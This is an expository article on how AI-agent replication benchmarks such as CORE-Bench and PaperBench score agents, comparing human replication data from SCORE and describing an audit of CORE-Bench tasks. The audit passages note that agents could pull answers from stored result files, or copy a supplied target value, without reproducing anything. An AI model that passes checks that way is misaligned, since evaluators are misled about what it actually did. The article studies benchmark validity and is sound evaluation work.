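# Measuring AI agents' replication ability when setup and retrieval work is removed

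## What a replication test can hand to the agent

Replication benchmarks are sets of tasks that measure how well AI systems can replicate published results. In each task, the system has to produce some of a study's numbers or a verdict on its main claim, and the benchmark's designers compare the answer with one they already have. Such tests now exist for machine learning, medicine and the social sciences. One reason for building them, given by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) in *CORE-Bench*, is that authors could use a capable system to check their work before publication, and journal editors could use one to check submissions. Another is to track what AI can do without help. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) offer *PaperBench* as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of three leading AI companies.

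Replication tests differ in how much of the work their designers do in advance. Some give the agent the authors' code and data on a machine where everything already runs, while others give it little more than the paper. Two scores can therefore both be labeled "replication" but measure quite different abilities.

### From a paper to a verdict

In an invented paper, two economists study 400 towns, some of which made bus travel free for people under 25. In the third column of their second table, they report that youth unemployment fell by 1.3 percentage points in the towns with free travel.

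Someone who wants to check that figure must first find the data. The authors posted their spreadsheet of bus fares, but the unemployment figures come from a national statistics office, which has since revised them. The checker must also find the code, and the web address in the paper no longer works. Next, the checker must set up the environment, meaning the operating system, language version and software libraries that the code needs. The authors used a 2019 version of the language R and a library that its maintainers have withdrawn. Their folder holds eleven scripts with no note on which one makes the second table, so the checker must find the right script before running it. The run prints forty regressions, and the checker must work out which of the forty coefficients belongs in the third column. Finally, the checker must compare that coefficient with the one in the paper and decide whether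 1.26 counts as 1.3.

These seven jobs fall into three stages. Retrieval is finding and obtaining the data, the code and any other materials. Setup is building the environment, fixing file paths and missing libraries, and working out which script to run. Analysis here means everything after setup: running the code, reading the result and comparing it with the paper. Human replicators often do all three.

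A great deal can go wrong during setup. Siegel and colleagues list unrecorded library versions, differences between processors and operating systems, and old libraries that clash with new hardware. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, ran into missing packages and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer, even though they had chosen studies whose results they could reproduce by hand.

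### Reproduction, reimplementation and replication

There are three ways to check the bus study, and they test different things.

Reproduction means obtaining the study's results again from its original data, usually by running the authors' code. Getting 1.3 again confirms that the code and data produce the published number. But if the authors put some towns in the wrong group by mistake, their code will repeat the mistake and still produce 1.3.

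Reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description without looking at the authors' scripts. An independent programmer may well not repeat the authors' mistake, so the new results could differ from the published ones. They could also differ because the paper left out a step, such as dropping towns with fewer than 5,000 people.

Replication, in the strict sense, means testing the claim on new data, for instance from towns in another country. A failed replication doesn't necessarily mean that the original authors did anything wrong, since free buses may matter less where most young people cycle.

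Reproducibility and replicability have fairly standard definitions. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties reproducibility to the same data and code, and replicability to studies that each obtained their own data. Reimplementation, which falls between the two, has no settled name. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) calls it "recreate reproducibility" and counts three cases: the checker lacks only the code, lacks only the data set, or lacks both and must start from the raw source. It puts robustness checks, which apply other reasonable analyses to the same data, in a separate category. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same scheme and places its own test under reimplementation.

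Outside such frameworks, usage is inconsistent. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, surveyed publications from many fields and found that some treat "reproduce" and "replicate" as synonyms, while those that distinguish them fall into two camps. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM, the computing society, swapped its definitions of the two terms to match other sciences. Even under the new definitions, ACM does not require new data for a result to count as "replicated"; an independent group need only obtain the result with artifacts it made itself.

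That helps explain the names of the benchmarks, many of which come from computer scientists. In PaperBench, to "replicate" a paper is to write its code from scratch without using the authors' code. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) also uses "replication" for rewriting and running the code, so both mean reimplementation. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses "reproducing" throughout, even for papers whose authors released no code. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) is the exception, because its tasks test a claim on new data.

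### Agents, artifacts and judges

The systems under test are agents, which are language models that act in a loop of issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The software that gives the model tools, prompts and memory is called the scaffold. Claude Code and Codex CLI are two examples. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also calls the scaffold an agent harness and distinguishes it from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the agent's steps and grades its outputs. Kohler and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.4, in several scaffolds and found clear differences in performance, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

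Artifacts are the materials authors release with a paper. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines them to include software, scripts and data sets, whether the authors created them for the study or the experiment generated them. In machine learning, they often include trained weights, the numerical values a model acquired in training. In social science, they usually come as a replication package, a folder of code, data and instructions.

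Grading is simple when the answer is a number. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accept a numerical answer that falls within the range those runs predict. Kohler and colleagues compare tables cell by cell. Grading a whole body of new code is harder, as is telling whether a number came from a real experiment. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade each paper, so they used an LLM judge, a language model that grades the agent's work, and had it check the work against a long list of small requirements. The judge in RECLAIM reads the logs and traces each reported number to the run that produced it. Kohler and colleagues avoid LLM judges for their scores because they think nobody has validated them well enough. Designers who do use them generally check them against human graders.

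### Conditional and end-to-end scores

How much does it matter if somebody else does the retrieval and setup? One formula gives a first answer. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, state it for any task that an agent must complete in a fixed order of steps. Applied to the three stages here, it reads:

P(whole task) = P(retrieval) × P(setup | retrieval) × P(analysis | retrieval and setup)

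P is the probability of success, and the vertical bar means "given success at". Each stage's success rate includes only the attempts that passed the earlier stages.

Suppose an agent tries to check 100 papers. It finds the materials for 50, gets the code ready to run for 40 of those, and completes the analysis for 36 of those 40. Its success rates on the three steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so its success rate on the whole task is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The same agent would score 0.9 on a test that supplies the materials and a working environment, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on a test that supplies only the materials.

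The 0.36 is an end-to-end score, meaning that the agent did all the work and its early errors carried forward. The other two are conditional scores, which measure success after somebody has done part of the work for the agent. All three are valid, but only 0.36 estimates how often the agent would succeed if a journal editor gave it a paper and nothing else. The two kinds of score can also improve by different amounts. If a better model raised the analysis rate from 0.9 to 1, the test with everything supplied could show no further improvement, while the end-to-end score would rise only from 0.36 to 0.40.

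Designers can also make a score conditional through their choice of papers. If they keep only studies whose code they could run, they exclude cases where setup is impossible, even if the agent still builds the environment itself. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their accuracies as conditional on "complete and executable replication materials".

Conditional scores are still worth measuring because, in the example, half of the end-to-end attempts stop at retrieval and yield no information about setup or analysis. Højmark and colleagues prove that when a task consists of fixed steps, estimating the steps separately gives a less noisy estimate of the whole than repeatedly running the whole task. Nguyen and colleagues grade the agent's search for new data, but then give it a data set they prepared themselves so that a failed search does not spoil the later stages. Removing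 work in this way could make a benchmark a better or worse measure of replication ability. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

### When the product misleads

The formula is exact if each rate comes from attempts that passed the earlier stages. It can be wrong when someone multiplies rates from separate tests, each with its own prepared starting point.

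One problem with multiplying separate success rates is that some papers are easier to replicate than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 papers have tidy materials, and that the agent can find the materials only for those 50. A separate setup test on all 100 might show a success rate of 0.95 on tidy papers and 0.65 on untidy ones, or 0.8 overall. A separate analysis test might show 0.98 and 0.82, or 0.9 overall. Multiplying these averages by the retrieval rate of 0.5 gives 0.36 again. But the agent gets past retrieval only on tidy papers, so the true end-to-end rate is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.47. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a statistics paper on multi-step tasks, gives the extreme case. If one hidden factor decides every step and is favorable half of the time, an agent passes two steps in a row half of the time, but multiplying the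 separate rates gives a quarter.

Retries also raise the true rate, by an amount that depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare agents that keep their progress after a failure with agents that must start again. If the agent in the example has five attempts, each at a single stage and with the same chance of success as before, it finishes with probability 0.82 when it keeps its progress and 0.67 when every failure sends it back to retrieval. Replication work probably contains both kinds of failure. A library that will not install takes up some time but leaves the downloaded data in place. An agent that has downloaded the wrong year's unemployment figures may get no error message, and if it notices the mistake when it compares the tables, it has to go back to the start.

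Agents may also skip a stage. For example, an agent that cannot get the authors' code to run might write its own from the paper and still arrive at 1.3. Højmark and colleagues saw the effect of skipping steps on ten multi-step tasks unrelated to replication. The product agreed with the measured success rate, within its margin of error, on nine of the ten tasks when they counted only runs that passed every step in order. The product was too low on seven tasks when they counted any run with a correct final answer.

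The product could also err in the other direction, because a prepared starting point may be cleaner than anything the agent would reach alone. An expert-built environment has the right library versions, whereas one the agent patched together may run but give slightly different numbers. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those from states the agent reaches itself, and they note that tests from prepared states cannot check this assumption. The product is therefore a rough guide to how much supplied work can matter, and the only sure way to learn an end-to-end rate is to run the whole task.

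### What designers can supply

Most things that designers can supply correspond to one of the jobs in the bus study. A link that somebody has checked saves the agent from searching for materials, but the agent must still download them and make them work together. Without trained weights, an agent checking a machine-learning result must first train the model, which can take far more computing time than testing it.

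The target value is the number that the agent should arrive at. It shows the agent which of a paper's many results to replicate and lets it see when something has gone wrong, but it also gives the agent an answer to copy. In RECLAIM, the agent receives the value, and a run that merely repeats it scores zero. Kim and colleagues delete the numerical results from the paper before the agent sees it, and Kohler and colleagues give their agents tables with the numbers blanked out.

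| What the agent receives | Job it removes | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Finished output of a successful run | Retrieval, setup and running the code | Reading the result |
| Working environment | Installing the language and libraries | Finding the right script and running it |
| Run command | Finding the right script and its settings | Running it and dealing with errors |
| Authors' code | Finding the code, or writing it from the paper | Getting it to run |
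| Data | Searching for the data and obtaining access | Preparing and analyzing them |
| Trained weights | Training the model | Testing the model |
| Checked links | Searching for materials and confirming that they are public | Downloading them and fitting them together |
| Target value | Choosing which result to check | Producing the number from a real run |

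## The retrieval and setup work that human replicators do

When nobody has prepared a study in advance, the replicator has to do every job in the table above. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 2019, produced a large record of people doing this work. It aimed to learn whether people or software can predict which published findings will hold up. Checking those predictions required replications, which the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, coordinated. According to the center's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part in the program, which drew its claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioral science journals.

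### One replication from claim to report

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) describe the SCORE replication procedure in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. First, someone picks a claim from the paper, which has to be a positive result backed by a statistical test. In the invented bus study, this would be the fall of 1.3 percentage points in youth unemployment. The paper then needs a team with the right expertise and enough time, and most papers never get one. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164.

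The team asks the original authors for their methods and materials, then looks for data that the original study did not use. Teams collected new data themselves for 98 of the 164 papers and searched for existing data for the other 66. The bus team would also search for existing data, because it could hardly collect its own on 400 towns. It needs another country where some towns introduced free travel for young people and others did not, and where a statistics office publishes unemployment by age for each town. It would be easier to add a few more years of figures for the original towns, but then much of the data would be the same as in the original study. SCORE teams ran 27 such "hybrid" replications, and Tyner and colleagues left them out of their main results because they were not independent of the original studies.

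If the team finds a suitable country but the figures for small towns are confidential, getting access can take considerable work. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), SCORE's companion study of reproductions, lists the conditions attached to restricted data in eleven economics papers. To use Norwegian records of sickness absence, researchers must work at a certified institution and apply through Statistics Norway. For a US survey of immigrants, they must submit a proposal and work out a data protection plan with their university's ethics board. Private companies sell other data sets. Miske and colleagues did not try to meet such conditions and counted the data as unavailable.

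Next, the team has to turn the raw figures into the variables in the claim. For example, the new country may report unemployment for ages 15 to 29 instead of under 25, or some towns may have made buses free only for students. The team decides how to handle these differences in a design and analysis plan, which an independent editor sends to reviewers. The reviewers include at least one of the original authors if any of them agrees. The team then preregisters the approved plan, which means filing a dated copy in an online registry before doing the research. In SCORE's early reproductions, analysts also had to show that their code worked on a random 5% of the data before the editor let them continue.

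By the main criterion, a replication succeeds if the new result is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and has the same pattern as the original. The bus team could therefore succeed with a fall of 0.5 points instead of the original 1.3, or find a fall of 1.3 points and still fail because the estimate was too noisy. In SCORE as a whole, 80.8 of 164 papers (49.3%) passed. The count is fractional because a paper with several claims can pass on some of them. The rate was much the same whether teams collected new data or found existing data, but it varied far more with the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

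Finally, the team writes a report, and people who did not work on the replication check it. The data and code go into an archive. Nguyen and colleagues built ReplicatorBench from SCORE's reports.

### How often people can get the data and code

Reproducing a paper's results requires the original data. Miske and colleagues looked for the data and code of 600 papers. Coders read each paper for links and availability statements. If that failed, they searched the web for about ten minutes, checking the journal's site, common data repositories and the authors' own pages. If anything was still missing, the team emailed the corresponding author.

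The team obtained both data and code for 122 papers, only the data for 24, only the code for 24, and neither for 430. They therefore had the authors' data for 146 papers, or 24%. At the end of the process, 478 papers still lacked data, code or both, and the team's rules required an emailed request to the authors for each one.

Miske and colleagues got the data for 54% of papers in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education. Journal rules may explain some of the difference between fields. The team got data for 66% of papers from journals that required authors to share data and code, and for 16% from journals with no sharing or checking rules.

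Miske and colleagues acknowledge that more effort would have turned up more data, and that some of their requests went out during pandemic lockdowns, when authors may not have been able to reach their files. They would still have found less if they had made less effort. *An empirical assessment of transparency and reproducibility-related research practices* surveyed 250 social-science articles from 2014 to 2017 and counted only what the articles themselves indicated was available. Of the 156 articles to which the question applied, 11 indicated that raw data were available and 2 indicated that analysis scripts were.

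### How success changes with what people have

Miske and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results of 145 papers. For some papers, they had no data from the authors but could get the source data the authors had started with, such as census files. The analysts then had to clean and combine the files themselves. A reproduction counted as precise if it matched every reported statistic that the team checked, and as approximate if it came within 15% of the reported values, or within 0.05 for p-values.

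| What the analysts had | Papers | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 88.1% | 75.0% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 72.9% | 43.2% |
| Source data only | 39.7 | 38.1% | 11.0% |

These figures come from the accepted manuscript, which gives the fullest breakdown. The final version in *Nature* covers 143 papers and differs slightly. The Center for Open Science gives the final version's rates for papers with data and code as 91% and 77%.

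When analysts had both data and code, they began with a "push-button" attempt, running the code with as few changes as possible. They were told to spend no more than 30 minutes on it, not counting long computations. This precisely reproduced the results of 62.6% of the papers. Further work on the code raised the figure to 75.0%, so about one in six of the precise reproductions needed more than the push-button attempt.

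Overall, 72% of the 145 papers reproduced at least approximately, which is 17.5% of all 600 papers. Miske and colleagues report both figures and say that the right one depends on the question. In the terms used earlier, 72% is a conditional score, and 17.5% is close to an end-to-end score for human analysts. The end-to-end figure is probably a little low, because analysts did not finish an attempt on every paper for which they had data.

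Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so the table doesn't prove that having the code makes people more successful. *The reliability of replications* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning teams to receive either the original study and its code or only a description of the methods and results. Teams with the code confirmed the original results, meaning the same sign and the same side of the significance cutoff, 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams without it. The gap was much larger for numbers that matched to the second decimal place, at 76.9% against 48.1%. If the same is true of agents, supplying the code will raise scores most on benchmarks that demand exact numbers.

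### Reproduction by the Institute for Replication

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who reproduce published studies, mostly avoids the retrieval problem by choosing papers whose materials are already public. Its editors recommend some of the reproducers. Others join "replication games", one-day events for small teams of researchers from the same subfield. About three weeks before the event, each team gets a shortlist of around five studies, picks one and starts studying its replication package. Afterward, the team writes a report, which the institute shows to the original authors and then publishes with any response they make.

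*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 110 papers, all published in 2022 or 2023 in 12 journals that require authors to share data and code. The results were computationally reproducible in 85% of cases. In the rest, some code or data was missing, or the code did not run or gave inconsistent results.

Reproducers did a good deal of setup work to reach that 85%. They repaired file paths and added missing software packages, and Brodeur and colleagues did not count such problems as failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often a replication package runs as the authors left it. Most replication packages contained data that the authors had already cleaned, and only about 30% included the raw data and the cleaning code. Teams still spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, including time spent checking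 whether the results survived other reasonable analyses. About a quarter of teams said they chose their paper partly for the time it would take, so the sample may lean toward easier cases.

About 95% of the authors the institute contacted responded, and some supplied data or explained how to get access. SCORE's experience might suggest a far lower response rate, but the institute was sending authors a finished report on their own recent paper, whereas SCORE was asking for files that could be ten years old.

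Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64% (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). This is below the 73% that SCORE analysts achieved with data but no code. The comparison is loose, because Raff often had to build a whole algorithm, while a SCORE analyst usually had to rebuild a statistical analysis.

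### People working with and without an agent

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small randomized experiment to measure how much of this work an agent can take over. They chose 20 papers, a mix of machine-learning papers that had won conference awards and social-science papers from an Institute for Replication data set, and picked one result from each to reproduce. Five of the study's authors, all with master's degrees in data science and some experience of this kind of work, served as evaluators. None of them evaluated a paper they had seen during the selection.

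Each evaluator worked on ten papers, five with an agent and five without, and every paper had at least one attempt of each kind. There were 50 sessions in total, each limited to three hours. In the sessions without an agent, evaluators could search the web but could not use generative AI, including the AI summaries in search results. In the other sessions, they worked with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4. The agent could run code without asking for permission, but it had instructions to stop and consult the evaluator if two or three attempts failed to solve a problem.

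Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with an agent (p = 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because 5 of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the evaluator started the machine and the agent, and the agent did the rest. In the other six, human input ranged from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction after the agent had made major errors.

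After each agent session, the evaluator recorded where the agent had added value. The evaluator listed environment setup in all 25 sessions, running code in 23, identifying the main scripts in 20, and navigating the README and related files in 19. A benchmark removes most of this work when it supplies a working environment and a run command. However, the evaluator recorded impressions, not timings, so the answers don't show how much of the saved time came from setup. Nadgir and colleagues had also done some of the setup before the agent began by preparing environments with Python and R support.

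The session logs show a similar pattern for blockers, the problems that held up progress. In an AI-assisted analysis of the logs, humans left 11 of 60 blockers unresolved, while agents at least partly resolved all but 2 of 114. On 39 occasions, a person and an agent met the same kind of blocker on the same paper. The agent recovered more fully in 11 cases, the person in 6, and they tied in 22. On four papers, the agent completely repaired missing or broken files in the authors' repository when the human could not.

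The totals of 60 and 114 need to be interpreted with care because agents ran into obstacles that people did not record, such as a missing program for reading PDFs or a slow installation that they mistook for a crash. The comparison also seems to cover only the sessions that the agent finished alone, which would leave out the six where it needed help. The evaluators' own tally across all 25 agent sessions is less favorable to the agents, since 10 of the 30 blocker events they noted required human intervention.

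The study has other limits. With 20 papers and five people, it can't show whether agents help more in some fields than in others. The evaluators knew when they had an agent, and because they also wrote the study, they may have hoped for a particular result. The tasks had published numbers but no verified correct answers, so the experiment measured speed and recovery from blockers but not accuracy. The papers all used Python or R, had a clear numerical target and needed an estimated 45 minutes or less of computing. Award-winning papers may also be better documented than most. Nadgir and colleagues add that someone who reproduces a study by hand may understand its code and data better, a benefit that completion times don't measure.

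### Clerical work and scientific judgment

Much of what these replicators did was clerical, meaning that each task had a right answer a competent person could recognize. Checking whether a download link works, installing an old library, correcting a file path and finding the script that makes the second table are all clerical tasks, even when they take hours. The agents in the randomized study did most of this work by themselves.

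Deciding whether a new data set is a fair test of a claim is a different skill. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behavior that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim, and these may not be stated in the paper. The bus team would face the same difficulty with data from a country where free travel came with a new job-training scheme. SCORE told its teams to aim for a "good faith" test and had reviewers examine each design, but Tyner and colleagues accept that reviewed designs can still be wrong. Nadgir and colleagues' experiment has little bearing on this skill, since nobody in it had to find new data.

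Judgment also matters when everyone has the same data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), another part of SCORE, covers 100 studies. At least five analysts independently reanalyzed one claim from each study, choosing their own methods. The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came within a narrow margin of the original effect size. Two sound analyses can therefore produce different numbers, and a grader who accepts only the published number would mark many defensible answers wrong.

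The two kinds of work are often hard to separate. An analyst who rebuilds a data set from census files has to download the right tables, which is clerical, but also decide which households to drop and how to treat missing incomes. If the paper doesn't mention these choices, the analyst must guess what the authors did or decide what would be reasonable. This may be one reason why SCORE analysts did much worse with source data than with the authors' own files. An agent that is given a cleaned data set skips these decisions as well as the download.

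## CORE-Bench: the same papers with and without a working environment

CORE-Bench can measure how much a working environment helps an agent. Siegel and colleagues tested agents with the same questions about the same papers at three levels of help, so differences in the papers or questions can't explain why an agent scores lower at one level than at another.

### Ninety papers that already ran

The papers come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules", which are folders containing a study's code, its data and a description of the software needed to run the code. Visitors can rerun a capsule by clicking a button. Siegel and colleagues used capsules because they needed around a hundred papers they knew were reproducible, and checking a single paper from scratch can take hours.

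Siegel and colleagues began with all 5,090 capsules on the site and applied ten criteria. A capsule had to belong to a publicly accessible paper in computer science, medicine or social science, use Python or R, and contain a README, the file explaining how to use the code. To keep costs down, it had to run in under 45 minutes and take up less than 10 gigabytes. A fairly simple command had to reproduce the results, the output had to be clearly labeled, and the results had to vary little from run to run. Finally, the code had to work when the researchers ran it on their own machine.

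The bus study would probably fail several of these tests, because its scripts come with no guide and a statistics office holds half of its data.

The criteria ruled out most of the capsules on CodeOcean. The site had 1,259 capsules in computer science that used Python or R, 270 in social science and 128 in medicine. The final 90 papers include 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Siegel and colleagues wanted similar numbers from each field but ran short of eligible capsules in social science and medicine, so the criteria probably excluded about nine in ten of the social science capsules and four in five of the medical ones. They acknowledge that many real papers would not qualify. They wanted a test on which a high score was possible, so that a failure could be attributed to the agent and not to the paper.

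CORE-Bench has between one and eight questions about the output of each paper's code, 181 in all. One question is about the accuracy of a neural network after its tenth round of training, and another is about a correlation shown in a plot of kitchen air quality. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly, and every task has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing. The correct answers come from running the code, even if the paper reports something else. An agent could therefore get full marks on a paper whose published table contains an error.

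### Three levels of help

Siegel and colleagues set aside 45 papers for developing agents and 45 for testing them. Each paper appears at three difficulty levels, with the same questions at each level.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | Code, data, a Dockerfile and instructions for using it | Run the Docker command, then find the answers |
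| Hard | Code, data and the README | Install the software, work out the command, run it, then find the answers |

A Dockerfile contains the instructions Docker uses to build a container, an isolated environment with the right operating system and library versions. An agent at the Medium level therefore doesn't have to install any software.

Even the Hard level leaves out much of the work that human replicators do. The agent already has the code and data, so it does no retrieval, except in a few cases where the code itself downloads a data set. The task also describes in plain English what to run, which helps the agent find the right script. The benchmark includes only capsules with a simple command, partly to make these descriptions easy to write.

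In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tested two agents, each with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. One was AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent they left largely unchanged. The other was CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT they adapted to the benchmark by adding a check on the format of its answers and some extra advice.

| Agent and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.00% | 57.78% | 21.48% |
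| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 44.44% | 32.59% | 16.30% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.56% | 37.78% | 6.67% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 8.89% | 2.22% | 2.22% |

Newer agents have far surpassed these scores, but this is still the clearest comparison of the three levels.

### What the gaps measured

At the Easy level, the best agent failed 40% of the tasks even though it only had to read results. The main difficulty was reading figures. With GPT-4o, CORE-Agent answered 88% of the questions about text correctly but only 59% of those about images. In one case, the answer was in a file called Figure_A17, but the agent looked only at Figures 2 and 3. Every level requires reading the output, so weak reading also lowered the Medium and Hard scores.

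GPT-4o scored about 2 points lower when it had to run a supplied container, a difference within the 4.5-point margin of error on each score. AutoGPT with GPT-4o did slightly better at Medium than at Easy. GPT-4o-mini lost 12 points in CORE-Agent, though its margins of error were more than 11 points at both levels. On one Medium task, it read the Docker instructions but tried to install everything by hand instead. More than 60 steps later, it was still opening the same file repeatedly.

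Taking away the container and the command lowered GPT-4o's score by another 36 points. Siegel and colleagues found that agents at this level often kept trying to install the same library until they reached the spending limit of $4 per task. One paper's code needed a feature from version 0.6 of the network-diffusion library, but the agent installed version 0.14.4, which no longer had that feature. It correctly suspected that it needed an older version but could not find out which one. Raising the limit to $10 on the development papers increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31%.

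The 36-point difference reflects both installing software and finding the run command, because the Hard level withholds both the environment and the command. The failures that Siegel and colleagues describe suggest that installation was the larger problem, and the plain-English description must have made the command easier to find. But they would have needed a fourth level, which supplied the environment without the command, to measure the two separately.

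Siegel and colleagues also gave CORE-Agent different advice at each level, so the comparison is between three slightly different agents. At Easy, they told it how to extract text from PDFs and to look through the whole results folder before choosing a figure. At Medium, they added advice on file paths, and at Hard, they told it to list and install the required packages before running anything. These differences probably matter little, because AutoGPT had no such advice and its score with GPT-4o still fell by 31 points from Medium to Hard, although they ran it only once.

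By the formula for multi-step tasks, a model's Hard score divided by its Medium score gives a rough success rate for setup. For GPT-4o this is 0.37, so it apparently completed the setup on 37% of the papers that it could otherwise have finished. For GPT-4o-mini it is 0.50, which would make the weaker model better at setup. More likely, GPT-4o-mini's Medium score is a poor baseline, because the model sometimes failed Medium tasks by not using the container at all.

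### How the gap closed

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on several benchmarks, kept testing new models at the Hard level. It used a version of CORE-Agent rebuilt on a different software library. The best score with this scaffold was 51%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 42%.

In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead and scored 78%. The leaderboard's developers checked the result and announced it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model and the papers were the same, so the scaffold alone added 36 points, as much as GPT-4o gained in 2024 from a working container and a run command. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also lists a lower API cost for the Claude Code run, $87 compared with at least $153 for Opus 4.5 with the earlier scaffold, which scored 42%.

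Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 44% to 62%, but lowered Opus 4.1's by about 9 points. The leaderboard's developers were unsure why. They suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed advice, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

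Corrections to the grading then raised the score from 78% to 95%. Where the three original runs had given identical numbers, the grading script allowed no variation, so it rejected answers that differed only by rounding error. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one reasonable answer. These problems affected eight tasks, and the developers judged the agent's answers correct on all eight. They had not noticed the problems when they built the test because the best agents then scored around 20%, and few answers had been close enough to correct to reveal them.

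They also removed one task because its code had to download a data set from a web address that no longer worked. This was reasonable, since no agent could have passed. But dead links are an ordinary part of replication, and without that task the 95% covers only tasks whose data is still available.

With Hard scores this high, a supplied environment could add only a few points on these papers.

### What an audit found in the tasks

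Once agents were passing nearly every task, Nadgir and colleagues audited the 45 test tasks at the Hard level. They published the audit in June 2026, in the same paper as the randomized experiment with human evaluators. They used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, and read the logs of every failed task and every task the search had flagged.

They found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had grading problems, four were impossible, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had an incorrect reference answer. The impossible tasks depended on data or software that was no longer available, or on results that changed from run to run. One capsule had given the same answer in all three original runs, but gave different ones when Nadgir and colleagues ran it twice more.

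In another 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, the agent could get the answer from files already in the folder, without reproducing anything. For example, one task was to count how many of a set of counterarguments were about methods, which a one-line command could do from a stored spreadsheet. When a capsule contains its own results, the Hard level becomes something like the Easy level, since the agent only has to find and read them.

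In one of the faulty tasks, the environment changed the result without causing an error message. The task required a value from a curve that measures a classifier's accuracy. The paper's original runs used Python 3.6, and running the same script in Python 3.12 with newer libraries gave a different value. An agent at the Medium level would not have this problem, because the container fixes the version. At the Hard level, an agent could install everything successfully, run the paper's code and still get the answer wrong.

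Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. They also relaxed the grading, for instance by accepting an unrounded number where the answer on file was rounded. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent passed all 39 tasks, and several versions of Codex CLI passed 38. The high scores therefore did not depend on the shortcuts that the audit removed. But with so few tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%.

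The audit also tested whether these results carry over to other fields. Nadgir and colleagues assembled 19 tasks that Siegel's team had not used: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They ran twelve configurations of Codex CLI, which scored between 84% and 100%. The change of field therefore made little difference, though each task accounts for more than 5 percentage points of the score. The new tasks have the same structure as the old ones, and Nadgir and colleagues again removed faulty ones, so the test is weak evidence about papers with messier materials.

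### How the scaffold affects setup

CORE-Bench v1.1 also shows how much setup depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 passed 95% of the tasks in Codex CLI but only 51% in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 had a perfect score. Accuracy can also vary between versions of the same scaffold. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in Codex CLI 0.122 than in 0.130.0, where it issued fewer commands and wrote much less.

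These comparisons are not entirely fair, because the scaffolds ran under different limits. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and at most one retry, while the others had 45 minutes and up to three retries. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.6 found the bug and calculated the right answer, but ran out of time before submitting it.

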